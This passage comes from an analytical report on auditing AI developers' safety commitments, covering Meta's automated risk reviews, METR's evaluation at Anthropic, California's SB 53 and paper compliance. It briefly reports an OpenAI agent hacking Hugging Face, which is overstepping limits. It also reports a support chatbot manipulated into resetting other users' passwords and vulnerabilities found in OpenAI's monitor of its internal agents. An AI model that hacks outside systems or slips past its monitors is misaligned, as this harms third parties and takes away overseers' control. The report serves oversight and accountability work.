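| A committee | Lobby members separately before the meeting | Have members write down their views before they confer |
| Time limits | Submit just before a holiday; reviewers can ask a trivial question to restart the clock | Count working days, and log each pause with its reason |
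| Re-review after a model change | Call the new model a minor update, or split one change into several | Trigger the review from the model's identity and test results, and add up recent changes |

The checks also take time. They are easier to justify where a false description would let a team avoid a review that often finds serious flaws.

### Meta's automated assessments

Meta's recent reform relies on risk tiers and on teams' descriptions of their own products. Until 2025, staff reviewers had to approve almost every new feature on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before it went out to billions of users. They assessed whether it could violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that the company intended to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

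Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases then gets what a company slide calls an "instant decision", which lists the areas of risk and the requirements the team must meet. Before launch, the team verifies that it has met them. People no longer review projects by default. They still review some, including those that involve new risks or on which the team wants more feedback, but the product team decides whether to ask for a review. The reform therefore shifts approval rights to product teams as well as saving labour. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* relayed a report by The Information that privacy teams might also lose authority over whether to delay a launch.

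Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", kept human experts for new and complex issues, and audited the automated decisions. But the internal documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, the company's deputy chief privacy officer, defended the plan more fully in a recorded interview in June 2025, *Meta's risk evolution* (Fennessy and Sherman, 2025). According to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association that held the interview, Sherman said NPR had mischaracterised the plan and that AI was not making risk decisions at Meta. By this account, the system automates decisions that people have already written down.

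If Sherman is right, the software should at least be consistent, and its weak points are the team's answers and any case the rules don't foresee. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, worried about the answers. He told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how fast they launch. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable. She thought a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI, with people checking the system.

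In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the privacy advocacy group EPIC, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) object to AI doing the assessment at all. They argue that AI can't identify new risks because it copies patterns, and that a system trained on Meta's past decisions would learn the company's past tolerance for harm. Their claim about new risks is too strong. By April 2026 Anthropic was holding back a model because it feared people would use it to exploit security weaknesses on a large scale, and a system that can find unknown weaknesses does more than repeat old assessments. Predicting how teenagers will use a feature is a different skill, though, and the point about past decisions applies to any system that learns from them. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also argue that Meta leaves its users to bear the harm. They want outside regulators to require assessments, and they want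 companies to publish them.

Meta has since gone ahead. In October 2025 it cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which cites reports that executives were frustrated with the team for slowing down products. AI would review low-risk updates, with people auditing them afterwards, and people would still review high-risk or new products. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* is more sympathetic, pointing out that the leaked passages of the memo mentioned a "consistent and automated process" but not AI, and that a company that had hired heavily in the early 2020s might simply have improved its controls enough to need fewer people. But the affected teams seemed to be the ones handling Meta's 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, which required it to pay $5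 billion and have independent privacy audits every other year until 2039.

By March 2026 Meta had widened its privacy review into a company-wide programme covering privacy, safety and security. Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, describes the programme in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026). Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. AI fills in much of the documentation, scans product proposals for problems, and in most cases does a first pass, while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact cases. Meta intends manual processes to be "the fallback". Protti says the programme finds risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently, but gives no figures for flaws caught, flaws missed or time saved, and doesn't say whether experts check every case.

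In May 2026 hackers found that they could ask Meta's AI support chatbot to reset the password of someone else's Instagram account. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that the attackers breached 20,000 accounts and could see personal data such as phone numbers and birth dates. Meta blamed failed internal checks rather than the AI agent, fixed the flaw, and paused one experiment while leaving its other AI products running. No public evidence connects the flaw to automated risk review, and human reviewers also miss such flaws. Meta could check whether automated review played a part by tracing the chatbot's approval through its records.

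Automation may well pass the cost-benefit test. Suppose human review catches 50% of serious flaws, while automated review catches 20% with almost no cost or wait. Using the earlier figures, automated review saves $20,000 per release. Human review saves $50,000, minus $5,000 for the reviewers and $20,000 for each week of waiting, so it is better only if the wait is shorter than 1.25 weeks. Running the automated check first and sending doubtful cases to people could be better than either. The answer depends on the two catch rates, which Meta has not published.

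Audits after launch can estimate how much the system misses, but they prevent little of the harm. If a company automates 18,000 reviews a year and 1% of those changes have a serious flaw that the system missed, 180 flawed changes reach the public. Auditors who check a random 2% will look at 360 changes, about four of them flawed. A stronger test would have experts review a random sample before launch without seeing the system's decision. This would show which flaws only the experts catch and which only the system catches.

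### Screening requests before reviewing them

When AI fills in the forms, a complete and well-written request no longer shows that the team has thought about the risks. Software reviewers already face this problem with AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of code review. Nearly four in five had reviewed at least ten code changes written largely by AI. A similar share said that they had more changes to review since AI-written changes became common.

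Most respondents screened these changes before reviewing them in detail. About two thirds wanted the change to pass its automatic tests first, 57% wanted a clear description of its purpose, and 42% looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19% applied the same conditions regardless of who had written the change. The most common reason for putting a change off was a vague, AI-generated description, which 65% of respondents chose. Missing tests were chosen by 51%, as was large size without a clear breakdown. One respondent objected to AI use that saves the author ten minutes but takes the reviewer an hour.

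The researchers asked how likely reviewers were to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed the tests. Passing was enough for only some kinds of change.

| Type of change | Likely to accept if a person wrote it | Likely to accept if AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Reorganising code without changing its behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Code that affects logins or security | 8% | 5% |

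The questions about AI always came second and asked specifically about human explanation, so the gaps probably overstate the effect of authorship. The differences between rows are larger than these gaps. Hardly anyone would approve a security change without scrutiny, whether a person or an AI wrote it, which supports sorting requests by risk before author.

Respondents also proposed rules for their own teams. In a third of the 171 usable answers, they asked for evidence suited to the type of change, such as a plan for undoing a database change. Other proposals were to have the person responsible for security approve changes to logins or permissions, limit how many AI-written requests one contributor could have open, or split large changes into smaller stages. An AI developer could adapt most of these. For example, a review body might not consider a request for a new model until it includes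 the model's test results, a short account of what has changed, and the name of someone who can answer questions about both.

These are volunteers' accounts of how they review code, and people may be less strict when they are busy, as reviewers seem to have been at the software company where output doubled. Screening also lets a review body understate its waiting times. If the wait is measured only from when reviewers accept a request as complete, they can send it back three times and still report a short wait, so the log should start at the first submission.

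## Testing whether practice matches the written policy

Faster reviews and better approval rules achieve little if teams don't follow the process. An audit checks this by comparing a company's promises with what happened on particular releases. Internal auditors and outside evaluators can use the same method, though outsiders usually see much less of the evidence.

### Turning a promise into a test

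The auditor first rewrites each commitment as a statement that could be false. Suppose a developer's safety framework contains the sentence "We evaluate our models for dangerous capabilities before deployment." Almost any conduct would satisfy it, because it doesn't specify which models, which tests or what counts as deployment. The auditor could rewrite it as "For every frontier model released between January and June, the company completed every test in its framework on the released version before anyone outside the development team could use it, and the person who approved the release had the results."

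The auditor should settle this wording with the company before looking at any evidence, so that neither side can adjust it to fit the findings. Some commitments, such as a promise to take "appropriate" measures, can't be tested unless the auditor invents a standard. The auditor should list these separately as untestable and not count them as met.

The next step is to name the evidence that would settle each part of the statement. Naming it in advance makes it harder for the company to substitute weaker evidence.

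| Part of the statement | Evidence that would settle it | Weaker evidence a company might offer |
|---|---|---|
| The company finished all the tests | Raw results with automatic timestamps | A summary in the system card |
| It tested the version it released | The same digital fingerprint of the model's files in the test log and the deployment log | The same product name in both |
| It tested before anyone else used the model | The first outside request in the access log | The date of the launch announcement |
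| The approver had the results | A record of when the approver opened them, with written reasons for the decision | A signature |

### Choosing which releases to examine

The auditor then picks releases at random from the deployment logs, which automatically record what went live and when. The review body's files are easy to get, but they cover only the releases that somebody submitted for review. Suppose a company made 200 releases in a year and 20 of them bypassed review. An auditor could read all 180 review files without finding one bypass. A random sample of 30 releases from the logs would contain three bypasses on average and have about a 97% chance of containing at least one.

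Deployment logs have gaps too. A team might switch on a feature by editing a settings file, and researchers might use a new model inside the company for months before any launch. Comparing the logs with a second source, such as the bills for running models, helps estimate how many releases are missing. Suppose the logs list 190 releases and the bills show 100, of which 95 are also in the logs. The logs include 95% of the releases in the bills, which suggests about 200 releases in all (190 / 0.95). Since 195 appear in at least one source, about five are missing from both. That is probably an underestimate, because anyone hiding a release would try to keep it out of both.

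Breaches are also unlikely to be spread evenly, so the auditor can examine extra releases where breaches seem most likely, such as launches just before a deadline or changes that the team called minor. The auditor needs to report those results separately, because adding them to the random sample would exaggerate the overall breach rate.

### Comparing dates and interviewing staff

For each release, the auditor puts the tests, approvals and launch in order. Here is an invented example.

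| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Testers finish the dangerous-capability tests on version A | Test log |
| 6 March | Researchers train the model further and produce version B | Model registry |
| 9 March | Staff across the company start using version B | Access log |
| 11 March | The decision-maker approves the release | Signed approval |
| 16 March | Customers get version B | Deployment log |
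| 19 March | The team finishes the test report | Edit history |

This release would pass a check that looked only for test results, a signature and a report. But the testers never tested version B, and the decision-maker can't have read the finished report, though the raw results were available. Staff throughout the company were also using the model two days before its approval. That fails the testable statement above, but the company could object if its framework counts only public launches as deployment, so the wording has to be settled first. None of this proves that version B was dangerous. The extra training may have changed nothing important, but the company couldn't know that without testing version B.

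Interviews can explain a strange sequence of events in the log. The auditor should speak to the people who ran the tests and built the release, separately and without their managers. The auditor should ask a tester to describe one release from memory, before seeing the file, and then ask which test had the least time and what would have happened if it had failed the day before launch. These questions are more useful than asking whether the tester follows the procedure, because the answer to that is nearly always yes. Memories are unreliable, so when a tester's account conflicts with the log, the auditor needs a third source.

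The last step is to record what the auditor could not check. Suppose that in a sample of 30 releases, 22 met the commitment, two broke it, and six had too little evidence to tell. The breach rate in the sample is then between 7% (2 of 30) and 27% (8 of 30). Excluding the six would give 8% (2 of 24) and would reward a company for losing its records. The auditor should also note why each check failed, since a log deleted on schedule is less worrying than a refused interview.

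### What a clean sample can't rule out

Suppose the auditor finds no breaches at all. If the true rate of breaches is p, the chance of finding none in n random releases is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Releases examined, all clean | Highest plausible rate of breaches |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
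| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

So even if an auditor finds no breaches in 30 releases, the company could still be breaking its rule in almost one release in ten. The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every breach. If the auditor spots only half of them, the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

The formula applies when the company made far more releases than the auditor examined. If the company made only 40 releases and the auditor found no breaches in 30 of them, the other ten could plausibly include two breaches, or 5% of the total. If a developer launches eight frontier models a year, an auditor can examine all eight instead of taking a sample.

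### What public documents can show

Most outsiders have to rely on what a company chooses to publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government, most of them in 2023. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has outsiders red-team its models. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, which is a practical reason to settle on a testable version of each commitment before scoring.

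The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple, which signed up a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13.3%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company protected its weights. Companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how, and a detailed account could help a thief. Some of the companies mostly don't develop their own models, so the commitment hardly applied to them. Scores can also be too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they don't make models that produce either. Meta got credit for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption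 on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores therefore measure how much evidence of action each company has published, which is still useful for choosing what to audit. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only Google and Inflection published enough to show that they gave their trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority. An auditor with access to the other 14 companies might start with their trust and safety teams.

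### What companies admit

Companies know about failures that no outsider could find, and sometimes disclose them. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in October 2024, it acknowledged that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to its planned tests. It had also found that standard techniques might have improved the models' performance somewhat in some tests. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. The weak tests matter more for safety than the missed deadline because they can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

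Anthropic made a more serious admission in a 186-page risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, says Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content. After discovering the gap, Anthropic went back and changed its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The earlier rating had apparently relied on a safeguard that wasn't fully working. An auditor who compared Anthropic's documents with one another would have found them consistent, because their writers didn't know about the gap either, and finding it required checking what the classifiers were actually screening.

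Ranking developers by how many failures they admit would be a mistake, since a company that looks harder will find more. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same document, Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of such reports but came to value them because Anthropic revealed a good deal that it didn't have to. That view depends on Anthropic not having left out the worst failures. An audit can test this by checking a random sample. If the sample contains ten breaches and the company had already disclosed two of them, its self-reports probably cover about a fifth of the total.

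### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments with several levels of access. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

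In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of Anthropic's case that October. They worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions before publication. A review based only on a company's own report can find flaws in its arguments but can't verify the facts behind them.

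For its next, much more extensive project, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. However, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

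METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

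These figures matter for compliance because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for how much AI accelerates its progress. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Anthropic was less confident in the private version, Brinsa reports. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

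METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public wording may have matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out the doubt that readers needed to judge whether the threshold applied. Only someone who could compare the two versions would have noticed the omission, and the comparison takes little effort once an evaluator has both.

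The case also shows the limits of writing a commitment as a number. METR's plausible range, from 1.3 to 3, includes values below and above two, so it could not settle whether Anthropic had passed that figure. A company can deal with this by naming the measure in advance and treating the threshold as crossed once the upper end of the range reaches it. It also has to keep old versions of its rules, because thresholds change and an auditor has to establish which version applied when. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report.

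*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, after reading the assessment, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The filing leaves open whether the threshold already applied in August.

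Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's findings. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

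Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could undermine the caution its policy is meant to encourage. But the redactions also protect its commercial position, and outsiders can't tell which ones were necessary. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through the evaluation, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. A second evaluator with the same access could make readers less dependent on METR, even if it published only whether it agreed.

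Inside access can also let evaluators attack a safeguard instead of reading about it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this during a three-week exercise at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

### When a false statement can break the law

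METR could examine only what Anthropic allowed. A regulator may be able to demand evidence, and a law can penalize false answers. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required some developers to follow a published framework. This duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The frameworks must cover the company's own use of its models and the security of unreleased weights, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Developers must also regularly send California's emergency services office their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to another firm, O'Melveny. These reports matter because a company can use a model internally long before the public hears of it.

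Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements (McGuireWoods, 2025). The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A company isn't liable for a false statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. It can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it has to justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could then compare the full text with the public version.

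The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of these models, and following the code is one way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. The code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code and AI Act |
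|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Publish a framework and comply with it | Write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| Around release | Publish a report that summarises the risk assessments | Send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards |
| Checks on compliance | Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | Review at least once a year whether the company followed its framework, and record departures and reasons |
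| Enforcer | California's attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European duty to record departures comes closest to the audit described here, although the company reviews itself and the public may never see the result. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million (3% of revenue) in Europe, but at most $1 million per violation in California. California's attorney general could seek penalties for many violations, but would have to find them first. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, so there has been little time for a European case.

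### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group argued that a model with this rating needed safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

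OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report.

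The two sides read the commitment differently. If it requires these safeguards for every model rated high for cyber risk, the release apparently broke it, but if it covers only those that also have long-range autonomy, OpenAI complied, provided the model lacked that autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. That last argument is strong even if OpenAI's reading is right, because a company that explains a rule in the same document that reports its compliance can choose a reading under which its product complies.

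The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the office has since opened an inquiry into OpenAI, after one of the company's agents hacked the AI firm Hugging Face. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that the office has also announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", who may help it check technical claims. Without such staff, the office would find it hard to judge whether indirect tests of autonomy were good enough.

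### Do legal duties make promises vaguer?

Critics can argue that these duties will produce longer documents and weaker promises, and the incentive exists. A company that promises to run 12 named tests before every release breaks its framework if it runs 11, but one that promises "appropriate testing" can run three and claim to have complied. SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the company, which can also revise it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law as requiring a company to adopt a voluntary plan of its choice and be honest about it.

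The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute partly supports both sides. OpenAI's defence depended on ambiguous wording, which other companies' lawyers will have noticed. But the complaint led OpenAI to state publicly which condition it thought applied and what kind of evidence it had relied on. An investigator can now check that account against the test logs. Before 2026, a company could have ignored the same complaint at little legal risk.

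Researchers should be able to test whether the critics are right by counting the commitments in each developer's framework, before and after the law, that can be turned into testable statements. If the frameworks get longer while that number falls, the critics are right. Researchers would also have to check whether companies keep the remaining commitments more often, because ten commitments that a company keeps may protect people better than twenty that it ignores.

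Lawmakers can reduce the incentive to be vague by specifying some of what a safety policy must contain. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state both its goal and the evidence that would show it has been met. A law could require both for every safety threshold, along with a deadline for producing the evidence. Regulators could also interpret ambiguous promises against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with insurance contracts. A developer would then have a reason to write clearly before a release, when it can still change its tests.

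## Recognising compliance that exists only on paper

An audit can confirm that a company ran its tests, signed its approvals and filed its reports in the right order, yet miss that none of these steps could have changed the release. A team might test a model honestly, document a serious problem accurately, and still launch on the planned day because nobody with power over the launch had to act on the result.

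Paper compliance usually develops without anyone intending to deceive. Reviewers may lack power or time, rules may be too abstract to apply, and staff may write the documents after the decision has been made. A definition can leave out the riskiest case, or a company can change a commitment just as it becomes hard to keep. Each cause leaves different evidence and needs a different fix.

### Reviewers who can measure but not decide

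Some of the clearest accounts of powerless review are now dated. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. The interviews ended in July 2023, two months before the first safety framework appeared.

These staff had much more control over finding problems than over fixing them, since fixing a bias can delay a feature and measuring it disrupts nobody's plans. One applied scientist, whose company already had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, recalled being told for a major launch that the team had three months and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". Another interviewee's team built a fairness measure into the system its company used to compare versions of a product, then found that getting people to act on it was a separate problem.

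A company can recognise paper compliance by tracking what happens to reviewers' findings. Many of the interviewees knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions, so it is useful to ask any reviewer what became of their last five serious findings. An overall acceptance rate can mislead. If product teams accept 34 of 40 recommendations in a year, but the other six were the only ones that would have delayed a launch, the reviewers have influence only when their advice doesn't hold up a product. The company should sort recommendations by how much they would burden the product team, and check what happened to the most burdensome ones.

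An advisory role isn't a fault in itself. Several interviewees thought product managers should make the final decision because they have to weigh benefits and costs as well as harms. At some companies with established procedures, senior leaders read the documents closely and asked whether teams had picked flattering data. Advice can influence decisions, provided the person who rejects it has to write down why.

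Staff without such backing won changes by presenting an ethical problem as a legal risk or a product defect. Ahlawat and colleagues found that companies rarely prioritised problems that fitted neither description. A harm that affected a small group of people and broke no law could therefore be recorded at every stage of the process and still remain in the product.

### Too few people and too little time

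The broadest evidence on resources comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, published up to August 2025, in which researchers questioned or observed people who build AI in companies. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Teams often had to fit their tests into a product team's timetable, which left time only for a superficial check. Some practitioners feared their own work was turning into box-ticking. Startups tended to have even less room for responsible-AI work than large companies.

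The shortage can show up in who does the work. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed a volunteer whose company had laid off a senior ethics employee and then informally asked the volunteer to carry on some of the work. An organisation chart might still have shown somebody as responsible for it.

A more general sign is that testers had less time than the tests need. If the full set takes ten working days and the testers had the final model for four, they must have left something out or run it less thoroughly, and they should identify what in their report. The estimate of the time needed has to be current, because automation can make this year's tests much faster than last year's. Another sign is a limitation that appears in one report after another with a promise to deal with it next time.

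The figure of more than 120 studies is weaker evidence than it may appear, because a study can mention a shortage without measuring it. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied on interviews, with an average of 27 people each, and people who work on responsible AI probably tend to think it deserves more resources. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people while they work, and two ran controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written studies of the kind they were reviewing. Even so, many separate groups of researchers heard the same complaint over six years, and they are unlikely to have all been misled.

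Deng and colleagues also found progress. In earlier studies, staff often improvised tests for unfairness after a public scandal, but since 2023 more studies have described regular procedures, specialist jobs and oversight committees. Both findings can be true, because a company can create a committee faster than it can give the committee time or power.

Deng and colleagues cite the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on American employers, who responded to anti-discrimination law by building up personnel departments and formal procedures. Courts came to treat these procedures as evidence that an employer had taken care, even where its underlying practices had stayed the same. The legal scholar Ari Waldman later described a similar pattern in corporate privacy work. If courts treat AI review boards the same way, a board that changes nothing could still protect its company from liability.

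Little of this research covers frontier safety teams. Most of the 161 studies concern older predictive systems, such as credit scoring, and Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that researchers still need to study. A team that tests whether a model could help someone make a weapon may have far more money and influence than a fairness team had in 2021, but it may also have less time, because models come out faster. Most of what outsiders know about such teams comes from leaks, company disclosures and a few outside evaluations.

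### Rules that developers can't apply

More than 100 of the studies in the same review found that guidance was too abstract for everyday development. In one survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, companies struggled to use guidelines published by large technology firms because the guidelines didn't correspond to specific stages of development. A developer who has to "ensure fairness" but doesn't know what that requires can most easily comply by writing a paragraph about fairness.

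Risk assessments written only to complete a form tend to fit any product. A reviewer can test for this by removing the product names from three teams' assessments and asking a colleague to match each one to its product. If the colleague can't, the teams were probably just filling in the form. The reviewer can also ask two people to apply the same rule to the same release separately. If they disagree about what the rule requires, it needs rewriting before anyone blames the developers.

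*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) studied what happens when developers work directly with legal requirements. In November 2025, seven engineers or developers and one product owner from a small AI startup spent 90 minutes on 14 requirements that the researchers had drawn from the EU's AI Act. They described their current practice, proposed actions, and charted each action by its impact and the effort required.

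| How developers saw the requirement | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| It matched something they already wanted | Automatic logging of what the system does | One new tool met the requirement and helped them trace errors that customers reported |
| They were already doing it | Telling users that they are dealing with AI | They checked the existing design and documented it |
| It seemed disconnected from their work | Technical documentation, formal risk management, data governance | They rated all three as high effort and low impact |

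The middle row shows the reverse of paper compliance, since the startup followed the practice but did not document it. An auditor who read only the files would have marked the startup down for something it did well.

Paper compliance is most likely in the last row. The developers thought that technical documentation had "negligible" value apart from meeting the law. They already looked for risks while debugging and reviewing code, and saw the formal risk process as a service to auditors. Data governance was difficult partly because the developers couldn't tell which legal requirements applied to a startup that builds on other companies' models instead of training its own. The AI Act also provides for a simplified documentation form for small companies, but the form still wasn't available 18 months after the law passed.

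During the workshop, the developers began to ask who benefits from each requirement. They rated requirements that helped users or themselves as valuable, and those that mainly helped auditors and regulators as a burden. These ratings predict fairly well which documents people will write with care, but they're a poor test of which documents are worth having. An outsider can't verify a risk check that a developer never wrote down. A company can help by telling developers who will read a document and which decision it will inform. If there is no such reader or decision, the company should probably drop the document, unless the law requires it.

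The study is small, and its setting was unusually friendly. Jarvers was the startup's own AI governance officer, so colleagues may have been polite. The company's products also fell outside the Act's high-risk category, so it was preparing early for rules that might never apply to it. The researchers followed only three of the resulting actions in detail, so they mostly recorded attitudes. Several participants left with a better opinion of the rules, but seven of the eight still agreed that governance competes with product quality for time.

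### Breaking a commitment, keeping its letter, and changing it

Critics of AI companies often call three different kinds of conduct a broken promise. A company breaks a commitment when it does something the version then in force prohibits. It complies only on paper when it follows the wording but defeats the purpose. It openly changes a commitment when it publishes the new rule, with reasons, before acting on it.

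| Conduct | What a critic has to establish | What the company should do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a commitment | The text in force that day, and conduct that contradicts it | Record the failure and find its cause |
| Keeping only its letter | The purpose of the rule, and how the conduct defeated it | Rewrite the rule so that it requires the practice itself |
| Openly changing it | What the old rule would have required next | Defend the new rule on its merits |

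One episode can involve more than one of these. In 2024 Anthropic finished some evaluations three days late, which was a small breach. In the announcement that disclosed this, it also doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six, which was an open change. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had pushed teams to evaluate often rather than thoroughly. That is plausible, and it came with an admission that the company could have left out. But the change also meant that the next evaluation could come months later without breaking any rule.

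A company that openly changes a promise can still let people down. Employees may have taken jobs, and lawmakers may have held back from regulating, because of the old promise. They have a fair complaint even if the company never broke a rule.

### Testing GPT-4o against a fixed launch date

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises what three people told The Washington Post about the weeks before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. By their account, the company's leaders had set the date, and OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before a new set of tests for catastrophic risk had begun. Safety staff felt pressure to get through those tests in a single week. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

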